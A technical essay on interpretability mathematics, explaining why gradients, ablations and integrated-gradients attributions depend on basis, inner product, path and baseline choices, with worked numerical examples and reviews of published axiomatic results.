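A linear functional is a rule that takes a vector, returns a number, and preserves addition and scaling. The gradient g is one, since it takes a displacement δ and returns gᵀδ. A change of basis multiplies displacements by M and gradients by M⁻ᵀ, and these matrices are equal only when M is orthogonal. Gradients and displacements are therefore different kinds of object, but they are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length, and the phrase "moving along the gradient" treats them as the same.

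On a contour map of f, the contours close to a point are nearly straight and evenly spaced, and the gradient gives the number of contours that any displacement crosses. To find the direction that crosses the most contours per unit of length, we also need a unit of length that works in every direction. If one axis is temperature and the other is pressure, the steepest direction depends on whether the map shows pressure in pascals or bars.

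We need an inner product to define lengths and angles. We can write one as uᵀAv, where A is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. Maximising gᵀδ over displacements with δᵀAδ = 1 gives a direction proportional to A⁻¹g. This generally differs from the direction of g, but the two are the same when A is the identity matrix, which is the ordinary Euclidean choice.

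Two people who use the Euclidean inner product in different coordinates are using different inner products. If the second person finds the steepest direction in h′ = Mh and converts it back to the old coordinates, the result is (MᵀM)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient in the old coordinates. Murphy and Brostow show that the inner product of two gradients g and k changes in the same way, from gᵀk to gᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹k. The change of basis preserves all angles only if M is a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall scale factor.

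Gradient descent also assumes a Euclidean metric, because it adds a multiple of a gradient to a list of weights. The one-unit network in the background section computed kw(x₁ − x₂), and both (w, k) = (1, 1) and (w, k) = (2, ½) gave an output of 2 at (1, −1). Adding 0.01 times its partial derivative to each weight raises the output to 2.08 in the first version and 2.17 in the second. So two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after one training step, even with the same data and step size.

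### One quantity with two derivatives

Take f = h₁ − h₂ at (1, −1) and rewrite it with a = h₁ and b = h₁ + h₂. Then f = 2a − b, and M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| | h₁ | h₂ | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial derivative of f | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Drop in f on setting it to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The quantity a equals h₁ for every activation vector, but the partial derivative of f is 1 with respect to h₁ and 2 with respect to a. The derivative with respect to h₁ is taken with h₂ fixed, so raising h₁ by 1 is the displacement (1, 0) in the old coordinates. The derivative with respect to a is taken with b fixed. Since b = h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 1 then requires lowering h₂ by 1, and the displacement is (1, −1). Raising h₁ and lowering h₂ each add 1 to f, for a total of 2.

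Heat capacities are an example from physics. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume.

Ablation has the same problem. Zeroing h₁ moves the activation vector to (0, −1), where f is 1. Zeroing a while b stays at 0 moves it to (0, 0), where f is 0. Because f is linear, the attribution methods compared earlier all agree within each basis when the baseline is zero. Switching methods therefore can't settle whether the shares, which sum to 2 either way, should be (1, 1) or (2, 0).

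A derivative or an ablation "for a feature" therefore needs both a functional r, which gives the feature's value as rᵀh, and a displacement w, which specifies how to change it. If rᵀw = 1, replacing h by h − (rᵀh)w sets the feature to zero, and the result doesn't depend on the basis as long as r and w each transform by their own rule. In the (a, b) coordinates, the old ablation of h₁ subtracts a times (1, 1). This takes (1, 0) to (0, −1), where 2a − b is again 1.

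People who ablate a direction in a network often read the feature with a unit vector and then subtract along the same vector. Using one vector for both steps relies on the Euclidean inner product, even if they don't state it.

Statistics computed from the shares also depend on the basis. Shu divides the squared total of the contributions by the sum of their squares, so a ratio above 1 indicates reinforcement and one below 1 indicates cancellation. The shares (1, 1) give 4/2 = 2, but (2, 0) gives 4/4 = 1, which no longer indicates reinforcement. Grouping has a similar effect in a trained image classifier. Shu edited the backgrounds of 444 pet photographs. In 248 of them, the ratio was above 1 across 512 separate channels but below 1 once he summed the channels into two groups by the sign of their output weights.

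### Which measures survive which changes

The table below applies the rules above to other common measures. "Same" means that no basis change of that kind alters the value, "relabelled" means that the numbers stay the same but move to new positions, and "changes" means that some basis changes of that kind alter the value. Each change of basis converts the displacement and the baseline to the new coordinates along with the activation vector.

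| Measure | Permuting axes | Rescaling axes | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directional derivative along a stated vector | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Finite change along a stated vector | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Derivative with respect to one coordinate | Relabelled | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Effect of ablating one coordinate | Relabelled | Same | Changes | Changes |
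| Gradient times input | Relabelled | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Length (norm) of the gradient | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Cosine similarity of two gradients | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Top-k coordinates by size of gradient | Relabelled | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Rank of the Jacobian | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Singular values of the Jacobian | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
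| Eigenvalues of the Jacobian, same M at both ends | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The top two rows cover activation patching when it replaces a layer's whole activation vector. The displacement is the difference between two activation vectors, so it doesn't depend on the basis. Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, is the directional derivative along the same vector, so it doesn't depend on the basis either. Patching a single coordinate, however, depends on the basis as much as ablating one does.

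Rescaling an axis doesn't affect zero ablation, because zero stays zero when multiplied. It doesn't affect gradient times input either, as the one-unit network showed. (Invariance to such rescalings is also an axiom in arguments for integrated gradients.) Shifting the origin, h′ = h + c, can change the result of zero ablation. The next layer's bias can absorb the shift, but zero now refers to a different activation vector. Mean ablation is unaffected because the mean shifts too.

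Changing a coordinate's units can change the rankings without changing the network. If we record h₂ in units ten times as large, its value goes from −1 to −0.1 and the derivative with respect to it goes from −1 to −10. This puts h₂ first in the ranking by gradient size, by a factor of ten.

We can see the effect on the other measures by adding a second output, k = h₁ + h₂. The gradients of f and k are (1, −1) and (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. In the (a, b) coordinates they are (2, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of −0.45, and the length of f's gradient increases from 1.41 to 2.24. The Jacobian of the two outputs has singular values of 1.41 and 1.41 in the old coordinates, and 2.29 and 0.87 in the new ones. A singular value measures how much the Jacobian stretches a direction, so the map appears to stretch all directions equally in the old coordinates but some more than others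 in the new ones. Both Jacobians have rank 2.

### Attributions under input symmetries

The gradient rule also applies to models with input symmetries. Unlike a change of basis, which gives the same point new coordinates, a symmetry moves the point within the same coordinate system. For example, shifting a heartbeat recording by a few time steps gives a different input, but a model that detects abnormal beats should give the same output.

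Crabbé and van der Schaar consider models for which f(Sx) = f(x) for every matrix S in a group of symmetries. They ask that an attribution e transform in the same way as the input, so that e(Sx) = Se(x), and call this property equivariance. The gradient at Sx is S⁻ᵀ times the gradient at x, so plain gradients are equivariant if every S is orthogonal. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and single-feature ablation are guaranteed to be equivariant only if every S permutes the coordinates and leaves the baseline unchanged.

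The function x₁² + x₂², which rotations about the origin don't change, shows the difference between the gradient and gradient times input. At (1, 0), both are (2, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), where the gradient is (1.41, 1.41), which is (2, 0) rotated by the same angle. Gradient times input is (1, 1) there, so it doesn't match the rotated vector.

This failure is desirable because rotating the shares (2, 0) would change their sum from 2 to 2.83, although the output stays the same. An attribution with the completeness property must keep its sum, so in general it can't also be equivariant to rotations. It can be equivariant to permutations, because reordering the shares doesn't change their sum. It is natural to require equivariance when a symmetry moves whole features around, but I would not require it when the symmetry mixes features.

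Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the property on heartbeat recordings, molecules, point clouds, text and images, scoring each method by the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation. Neither Gradient SHAP (a gradient method with random baselines) nor feature permutation (which replaces features at random) got a perfect score. The permutation groups had more than 10³² elements, too many to test in full, so for the molecules and point clouds they sampled 50 symmetries per example.

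When a model is only nearly symmetric, its gradients can be far from equivariant. During the training of one image classifier, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradients became much less equivariant. A small error in a function doesn't imply a small error in its gradient. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

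### Three ways to supply an inner product

Euclidean lengths and cosines depend on the basis because we use the same formula after changing coordinates. If we also change A to M⁻ᵀAM⁻¹, the length of a displacement stays the same, and A⁻¹g transforms like a displacement. We then need an A that doesn't come from the coordinates. There are at least three candidates, each based on its own assumption about which changes count as equally large.

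The covariance matrix Σ of the activation vectors over a set of data becomes MΣMᵀ, which is the rule for A⁻¹. It therefore gives an inner product between gradients, gᵀΣk, which is the covariance over the data of the linear readouts gᵀh and kᵀh. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. The gradients g and k, which had a Euclidean cosine of 0 or −0.45 depending on the basis, now have a cosine of −0.6 in both bases. This is the correlation between h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The steepest direction for f is Σg = (1, −4), because a given change in h₂ is less unusual than the same change in h₁.

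Murphy and Brostow use this inner product to compare language models through the Jacobian lens, which expresses a layer's sensitivities in terms of output words. Between models of different families, their similarity score for late layers was 0.78 with Euclidean cosines and 0.91 with covariance weighting, where 1 means that the two patterns are proportional. The higher score remained after they removed the direction with the greatest variance, so one dominant direction doesn't explain it. This result doesn't show that covariance is the right choice. Using Σ means assuming that the chosen data represent the variation of interest, and that a change is small if such changes are common in the data, even though a direction may vary a lot and have no effect on the output.

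Fisher information instead measures a displacement by its effect on the output probabilities. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities and J the Jacobian of the scores from which the model computes them. The Fisher information matrix is

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a small displacement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how far they differ, is about ½δᵀFδ. F follows the same rule as A, so this length doesn't depend on the basis.

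Using the Fisher information matrix F as the metric assumes that internal changes matter only through the current output distribution. Take a two-class model that turns f = h₁ − h₂ into a probability with the sigmoid function. At (1, −1), F equals 0.105 ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of f, and the displacement (1, 1) has zero length because it leaves f unchanged. F therefore has no inverse, so there is no unique steepest direction. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes F invertible but brings back the Euclidean inner product that F was supposed to replace. F also varies with the activation vector, which makes it awkward for comparing features across inputs.

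Park and colleagues use one causal inner product for a whole language model. They choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are orthogonal. For two words with unembedding vectors γ₁ and γ₂, the inner product is γ₁ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ₂, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, with every word weighted equally. To derive this, they assume that the readouts of independent concepts are statistically independent for a randomly chosen word. This assumption leaves the scale of each concept free, and they set it to 1.

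The last two choices are closely related. Unembedding vectors act on the final activation vector as functionals, so the causal inner product corresponds to A = Cov(γ) for displacements. If we ignore the final normalisation, the Fisher matrix at the last layer is also a covariance of unembedding vectors, but with each word weighted by its predicted probability. The causal inner product is therefore the Fisher inner product for a model that assigns every word the same probability. This makes it independent of the context, but it also gives a rare word fragment the same weight as a common word.

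### When any smooth change of coordinates is allowed

So far M has been one matrix for the whole layer. A more radical position is that an interpretation should hold under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones such as polar coordinates, because the network computes the same function in all of them.

The rank of the Jacobian J is the only local structure that curved changes of coordinates preserve. At a given activation vector, such a change acts on small displacements through its own Jacobian, which can be any invertible matrix, so we can choose M and N freely in NJM⁻¹. Row and column operations then turn any J of rank r into a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Any two Jacobians of the same shape and rank are therefore equivalent. A low rank still shows that the later layer responds to only a few combinations of the earlier layer's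 coordinates.

Every Jacobian of rank r has coordinates in which its only nonzero entries are r ones, and no matrix of that rank can be sparser. So if all smooth coordinates are equally good, finding coordinates in which each feature affects only a few others is no evidence about the network. Researchers often look for such coordinates and take success as a sign that they have found the network's real parts.

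For one Jacobian at one point, this is correct. It gets weaker as soon as more of the network comes into view.

The ranks of the individual Jacobians between layers do not determine the rank of their product. Three layers have two Jacobians between them. If both are diag(1, 0), their product has rank 1. If one is diag(1, 0) and the other is diag(0, 1), their product is zero, even though each still has rank 1. No change of coordinates can alter the rank of the product.

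Comparing two inputs also adds information if the coordinate changes are linear. The function h² has slope 2 at h = 1 and slope 6 at h = 3. A linear change multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays 3. The curved change h′ = h² (for positive h) makes both slopes 1. In several dimensions, if the Jacobian J₁ at one input is invertible, linear changes preserve the eigenvalues of J₁⁻¹J₂, where J₂ is the Jacobian at the other input. So the claim that only rank is preserved depends on allowing curved coordinates, which few interpretability methods use.

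Where the Jacobian's rank is constant around a point, the constant rank theorem extends the argument from the Jacobian to the function itself near that point. Where the rank changes, the Jacobian at the point doesn't determine the function's local behavior, even up to a smooth change of coordinates. For example, x² and x³ both have a Jacobian of zero at x = 0, but no smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other, because x³ is one-to-one and x² is not. ReLU networks have many points where the rank changes, and a smooth change of coordinates can bend the boundary between two linear pieces but can't remove the kink.

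Invertible changes of basis preserve a Jacobian's exact rank, but they can change its approximate rank. The Jacobians of trained networks rarely have an exact low rank, so people look for a few large singular values followed by many small ones. For example, the Jacobian diag(1, 0.001) is close to rank 1, but multiplying the second coordinate of the later layer by 1,000 turns it into the identity matrix. Approximate rank is therefore defined only relative to an inner product in each layer.

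Sparsity can also survive linear changes of basis when it concerns activations across many inputs, because whether a sparse basis exists depends on the data and the network. If the activation vectors in a two-dimensional layer all lie on two lines through the origin, some basis gives each of them at most one nonzero coordinate, but no basis does this if they point in many different directions. If curved coordinates are allowed, this dependence disappears, because in two or more dimensions a smooth change can move any finite set of points onto a single axis.

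Some global structure, of the kind topology studies, survives even nonlinear changes of coordinates. For example, the set of activation vectors that give a certain output might form a closed loop or an endless line, and a smooth invertible map can stretch a loop but can't turn it into a line. I'd guess such facts could explain little of a network's behaviour, though it is hard to say.

### What restricts the choice

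The natural reply is that data, training and architecture each give reasons to prefer some changes of coordinates over others.

Input data often have structure that an arbitrary change of basis would destroy, such as which pixels are neighbours. Some of this structure persists inside the network. A convolutional layer can mix the channels at each location, but it can't scramble distant parts of an image, and a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token. Relying on this structure means using our own knowledge of the data, though the designers of a convolutional network have already done so.

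The data can be used to pick out directions within a layer. Choosing coordinates in which Σ is the identity matrix leaves only rotations and reflections free. Also using the Fisher matrix F, averaged over inputs, narrows the choice further. Under a change of basis M, the product ΣF becomes MΣFM⁻¹, so its eigenvalues are the same in every linear basis and its eigenvectors transform like displacements. If the eigenvalues are all different, this fixes a set of axes up to their order and signs. These axes are directions of large variance and large effect, but this does not establish whether they correspond to anything a person would recognise.

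Training gives a weaker restriction. Networks usually start from random Gaussian weights with equal variances, a distribution that is unchanged by rotation but not by stretching. Initialisation therefore favours an inner product but no particular axes. Another proposal is to accept only coordinates that are stable under small changes to the weights. If a slight change leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged but requires completely different sparse coordinates, the sparsity probably reflects the search for coordinates more than the network.

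Architecture restricts the choice of basis most firmly, because its restrictions can be proved. Murphy and Brostow consider a video classifier in which each block outputs the result of a ReLU. A change of basis M fits this architecture only if applying M before the ReLU has the same effect as applying it afterwards. An input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere passes through the ReLU unchanged, so column j of M must too, which means M can't contain negative entries. If an input has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the ReLU replaces the −1 with zero. It must therefore turn column i minus column j into column i, which requires column j to be zero wherever column i is positive. M is square and has no zero columns, so each column has exactly one positive entry, and no two columns have theirs in the same row.

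So M commutes with a ReLU only if it permutes the axes and rescales them by positive factors. The change from (h₁, h₂) to (a, b) does not commute with the ReLU, because applying it to (1, −1) before the ReLU gives (1, 0) and applying it afterwards gives (1, 1).

For units that pass through a ReLU, single-unit ablation and gradient times activation keep their values under every allowed change of basis, but gradient rankings and cosine similarities can change because each unit's scale is arbitrary. In a transformer whose normalisation allows only rotations and reflections, gradient lengths, cosine similarities and singular values are well defined. The gradient, ablation effect and attribution of an individual coordinate still depend on the choice of axes, which the architecture doesn't determine.

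## Axiomatic arguments for integrated gradients

The gradient at an input predicts small steps well, but it often fails over the full distance to a baseline. Integrated gradients gets around this by dividing the full step into many small ones. At each point on the straight line from the baseline r to the input x, the method multiplies every partial derivative by that feature's small displacement, and it then adds up the results. As the steps shrink, feature i's total approaches

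IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + t(x − r)) dt.

The integral is the average partial derivative along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate it with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The exact attributions sum to f(x) − f(r), so if the estimated ones don't, that is a sign of too few gradient computations.

With a zero baseline, the four small functions from the section on finite differences give:

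| Function | Point | Partial derivative along the line | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 for the first half, then 0 | 1 |
| Threshold: 10·ReLU(x − 1) | 1.1 | 0 for the first 10/11, then 10 | 1 |
| Interaction: x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | t for each input | (½, ½) |
| Redundancy: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 1 for each input for the first half, then 0 | (½, ½) |

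Integrated gradients equals the finite difference for a function of one input, but with two or more inputs it generally differs from both the gradient and single ablations.

The same formula works between two hidden layers. Let F be the function that computes a later layer from an earlier activation vector h, and let b be a baseline activation vector. The part of later feature i that comes from earlier feature j is

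Aᵢⱼ = (hⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ(b + t(h − b)) dt.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, compute integrated gradients for pairs of features in adjacent layers to map which features interact. They use a zero baseline and, as in the full gradient, treat the biases as weights on an extra, constant activation. A ReLU layer written this way has a constant gradient along the line from zero, so they can skip the integral and use gradient times activation. The drawback is that, for the threshold function at 1.1, x gets 11, as in the full gradient, instead of the 1 it received when the bias stayed fixed.

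### The axioms and the paths they allow

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. Besides implementation invariance, they use five:

- **Sensitivity.** If x and r differ in one feature and f(x) ≠ f(r), that feature has a nonzero attribution.
- **Dummy.** If f doesn't depend on a feature, its attribution is zero.
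- **Linearity.** The attributions for af + bg are a times those for f plus b times those for g.
- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to f(x) − f(r).
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values at x and equal values at r, their attributions are equal.

Completeness needs a condition on the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives on the diagonal, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the diagonal. They prove completeness for functions with a bounded rate of change that are differentiable almost everywhere along the path. The attributions exist close to the diagonal but are unstable there. Moving the baseline from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) changes them from (0.99, 0) to (0, 0.99).

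Other methods also satisfy the axioms. Path methods take the same integral along other curves from r to x. For the function x₁x₂, with r = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x₁'s share is the area under the curve and x₂'s is the area above it. The straight line gives (½, ½), and the curve x₂ = x₁² gives (⅓, ⅔). Raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives (0, 1).

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could change one at a time, so it is an average of path methods. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it gives (½, ½), but integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They object to the Shapley value mainly because it takes so much computation. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so even one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network.

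The result connecting the axioms to path methods comes from economics. In 2004, Eric Friedman studied how to divide a project's cost among people with different demands. He proved that the methods satisfying linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no coordinate moves away from its final value.

Sundararajan and colleagues apply this theorem to networks, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that it doesn't carry over as stated. In the cost problem, extra demand never lowers the cost, and no share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so an attribution method has to allow negative shares, and then paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For x₁x₂, a path that goes once anticlockwise around the unit square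 and then straight to (1, 1) attributes −½ to x₁ and 1½ to x₂.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. This excludes the loop around the square. They leave open whether, without this axiom, every method that satisfies the others is an average over paths of some kind.

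### From many paths to one

Lerma and Lucas found that symmetry only partly singles out the straight line among path methods, contrary to a claim by Sundararajan and colleagues. If two features start equal and end equal, the path must keep them equal throughout. Otherwise, symmetry places no condition on the path, so it can bend. For x₁x₂ at (1, ½), integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.25), and the bent path that Lerma and Lucas construct gives about (0.23, 0.27). (Their path is not always monotone, although they say it is. From (0, 0) to (1, 3) it starts by going backwards, but a smaller bend would fix this.) They regard the bent path as artificial and still recommend the straight line for its simplicity.

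*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* completes the argument for the straight-line path by adding affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, changing a feature's units or zero point, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. We can therefore rescale every feature that changes between the baseline and the input so that it goes from 0 to 1. These features now start equal and end equal, so symmetry requires them to stay equal along the path. This makes the path a straight line, and it remains straight when converted back to the original units.

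The paper gives other sets of axioms that also lead to integrated gradients, and some of them depend on judgements about particular functions. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value splits the output equally. The paper calls the equal split naive, but says that any single attribution method is unlikely to be best. This seems right, because the theorems show which axioms lead to the straight-line path, and someone who finds the equal split natural has no reason to accept axioms that rule it out.

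### Credit for inactive directions

Symmetry and affine scale invariance both refer to individual features, which is awkward in a hidden layer, where nobody chose the features. Bushnaq and colleagues instead add a fifth requirement to implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom: consistency under coordinate transformations. Suppose that one axis of a new basis points along h − b and the others are at right angles to it. Measured from the baseline, the activation vector has only one nonzero coordinate. That coordinate must get all the credit, because the other directions aren't active at this data point. (Linearity already takes care of the later layer, since mixing its features mixes their attributions in the same way.)

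Their argument that only the straight path meets this requirement uses a specially built function. With two coordinates, let p be the component along h − b, let q be the component at right angles, and let L be the length of h − b. The function, up to a constant, is

F = p · exp(−zq²), with z > 0.

On the straight line, q is always zero and F equals p, so p receives L and q receives nothing. Any other monotone path leaves the line and comes back. Leaving it lowers F and returning raises F again. The rise is larger than the fall because p has grown in the meantime, so q ends up with positive credit. Integration by parts gives the exact amount:

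credit to q = L − ∫ exp(−zq²) dp.

The credit to q is positive because the exponential is below 1 wherever the path is off the line, and p never decreases along a monotone path. No monotone path gives q negative credit, so averaging several paths can't cancel the positive credit. With more coordinates, the formula gives the total credit for all the inactive directions, so at least one of them must receive some.

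If z = 100 and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) goes through (1, 0), the inactive direction q receives 87% of the credit.

This calculation is correct, but the claim of uniqueness needs two further conditions. The claim relies on Friedman's theorem to exclude everything except averages of monotone paths, so for networks it also needs non-decreasing positivity, which isn't one of the five requirements.

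The other condition in the proof is that the curve in activation space stays the same when the basis changes. If we instead apply the attribution method afresh in each basis, every monotone path method, and even the Shapley value, gives no credit to inactive coordinates. For path methods, this is because a monotone path never moves a coordinate that has the same value at both ends. The straight line is therefore singled out by the requirement to use the same curve in every basis, which is stronger than the requirement that inactive coordinates get no credit. The stronger requirement is still reasonable for a layer whose basis is arbitrary.

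### Consistency is not independence

Integrated gradients can give different attributions in different bases even when the path is the same. For example, it gives (½, ½) for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) in the original basis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, changes the expression for the output to (p² − q²)/2 and the activation vector to (√2, 0). The attributions in the new basis are (1, 0), which have the same total.

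The fifth requirement makes this unavoidable. Only p is active in the rotated basis, so p must receive the full attribution, even though x₁ and x₂ warrant equal attribution in the original basis. A method that gave p only half would violate either this requirement or completeness.

The previous section described a feature by a functional r̂, which gives its value, and a displacement w, which changes it. The feature's share, its integrated gradient, is r̂ᵀ(h − b) times the average directional derivative along w. Once r̂ and w are specified, this product is the same in every linear basis. The axioms don't determine which pairs r̂ and w count as features, and the share was ½ or 1 depending on that choice.

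On a single data point, we can choose features trivially. For any activation vector, we can pick a basis whose first axis points along it, and in that basis this axis gets all the credit for every later feature. If we treated this as a discovery about the network, each activation vector would be its own feature, and we would learn nothing about how the network reuses a small set of directions across many inputs.

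Bushnaq and colleagues therefore combine attributions over a dataset, using the root mean square instead of the mean. If a feature adds 1 to a later feature on half of the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, its mean attribution is zero, but the root mean square is 1. Using the root mean square gives up completeness, because root mean squares don't add up the way the attributions do.

It can also hide interactions that matter on only a few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that they only want to know how strong an interaction is, and that a low enough threshold will keep the rare ones. An interaction with an effect of 1 on one input in 10,000 has a root mean square of 0.01, the same as an interaction with a constant effect of 0.01 on every input. Whether a threshold can separate rare interactions from weak, constant ones depends on the network.

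### Is completeness the right demand?

Some interpretability researchers reject completeness. They argue that when features interact, a sensible division doesn't have to add up, and that it is better to accept this than to force a total. The usual reply is that scores with no fixed total aren't normalised and so are hardly attributions at all. The example of x₁x₂ gives some support to both sides. Ablating either input lowers the output by 1, so the two effects sum to twice the output. Shares of ½ each sum to the output, but they don't match the effect of removing either input.

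*Feature Attribution from First Principles* objects that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. If f depends on a single feature, the two axioms fix that feature's attribution at f(x) − f(r), whatever f does near x. A large positive attribution therefore doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise, lower or not change the output. Sarpong and Commey cite a related impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues, that no attribution method has all of a small set of reasonable properties. These results are reasons not to use attributions as measures of sensitivity.

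The paper also proves that the attribution from any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals a gradient times x − r, plus the method's attribution for the remainder of the Taylor expansion. It concludes that all such methods behave much like gradient times input, but this holds only for nearly linear functions. The proof works for a gradient taken at any point, and the saturation function's gradient is zero at x = 2, so there the whole attribution comes from the remainder.

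Without the two axioms, a method can also give credit to features that the function ignores. One alternative the paper derives scores each of two features by averaging the output over the other feature's range. With both inputs between 0 and 1, this gives scores of (1, 1) for the redundant pair at the input (1, 1), but it gives the same scores for a function that always outputs 1.

Another objection is that the slope near the baseline is irrelevant, because the network isn't in that state when it produces the output. But for the saturation function, the slope is zero at the input and nonzero only in the half of the path nearer the baseline, so any method that explains the rise from 0 to 1 through gradients has to use gradients from that half. This defence works only if the comparison with the baseline is of interest. Points along the path may also be unlike anything in the training data,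 as ablated inputs may be.

### The baseline as an origin

The formula uses only displacements from the baseline, so choosing a baseline amounts to choosing an origin for the coordinates. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (½, ½) and the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The baseline (−1, −1) gives (0, 0), because the output there is also 1.

A feature that equals its baseline value gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels all get zero credit when the baseline is a black image. Zero can also be a meaningful value. In a medical model, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent a missing measurement.

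*FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that adapted forms of several axioms still hold. The adapted completeness axiom, for example, says that the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging removes the blind spot for a particular colour, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

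Experiments alone do not settle the matter, because they need a baseline too. The deletion test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with baseline values and measures how fast the correct class's score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier, using over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the choice of baseline values.

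Even for linear models, the best attribution method provably depends on how the test perturbs the input. If the test sets pixels to zero, the best methods include integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion. If it adds uniform noise, saliency maps and SmoothGrad do best. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear output by the feature's weight times its value, so that test rewards attribution. The effect of added noise depends only on the weight, so the noise test rewards sensitivity.

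Baselines for hidden layers also need to be consistent, meaning that each layer's baseline maps to the next layer's. Mean activations generally don't meet this requirement. Suppose that h is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the next layer computes ReLU(h). The mean of h is 0, which maps to 0, but the mean of ReLU(h) is ½. At h = 1, the attribution to h is 1, while the next layer's activation is ½ above its baseline. A zero baseline has the same problem whenever zero doesn't map to zero, as with a sigmoid. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by folding in the biases, so the constant activation also has a baseline of zero, a value it never takes.

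One can also choose a baseline for the input alone and run it through the network, which makes the hidden baselines agree automatically. Conductance, which Lundstrom and colleagues analyse, runs every point on the straight path from baseline to input through the network. The resulting path is usually curved in the hidden layers. For example, let x rise from 0 to 2, with h₁ = x, h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and output h₁h₂. Because h₂ starts to rise only once x passes 1, conductance gives h₁ and h₂ attributions of (½, 1½), while a straight hidden path gives (1, 1). No single method can keep the path straight in every layer and also follow the same inputs through all of them.

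Lundstrom and colleagues zeroed an image classifier's units in order of average conductance, starting with the highest. Accuracy fell quickly when the units were in a convolutional layer, but the order made little difference in a dense layer near the output.

### Curved coordinates and curved paths

A linear change of basis keeps straight lines straight, but a nonlinear change of coordinates generally bends them. Suppose x₁ is the amplitude of a signal and we record its square, the power, instead. This doesn't mix features, but the straight line in the new coordinates is the curve x₂ = x₁² in the old ones, and the attributions for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) change from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔). The Shapley value stays at (½, ½), because it depends only on the function's values when each feature is at either its baseline or its actual value. The argument for the straight line therefore depends on allowing only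 linear changes of coordinates.

Riemannian geometry provides a path that also stays the same under nonlinear changes of coordinates. It assigns an inner product to every point, which gives every curve a length, and replaces the straight line with a geodesic, a curve that is locally the shortest. If the inner product transforms correctly between coordinate systems, the geodesic is the same curve in all of them.

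The proposals differ in where the inner product comes from:

- *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a generative model on the images and takes a geodesic in its internal space. The aim is to keep the path close to realistic images, where a straight line would pass through unrealistic blends.
- Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, derive the inner product from the Jacobian of the network they want to explain. They approximate the geodesic with a nearest-neighbour graph for smaller models and with variational inference for larger ones.
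- *FRInGe* uses Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions.

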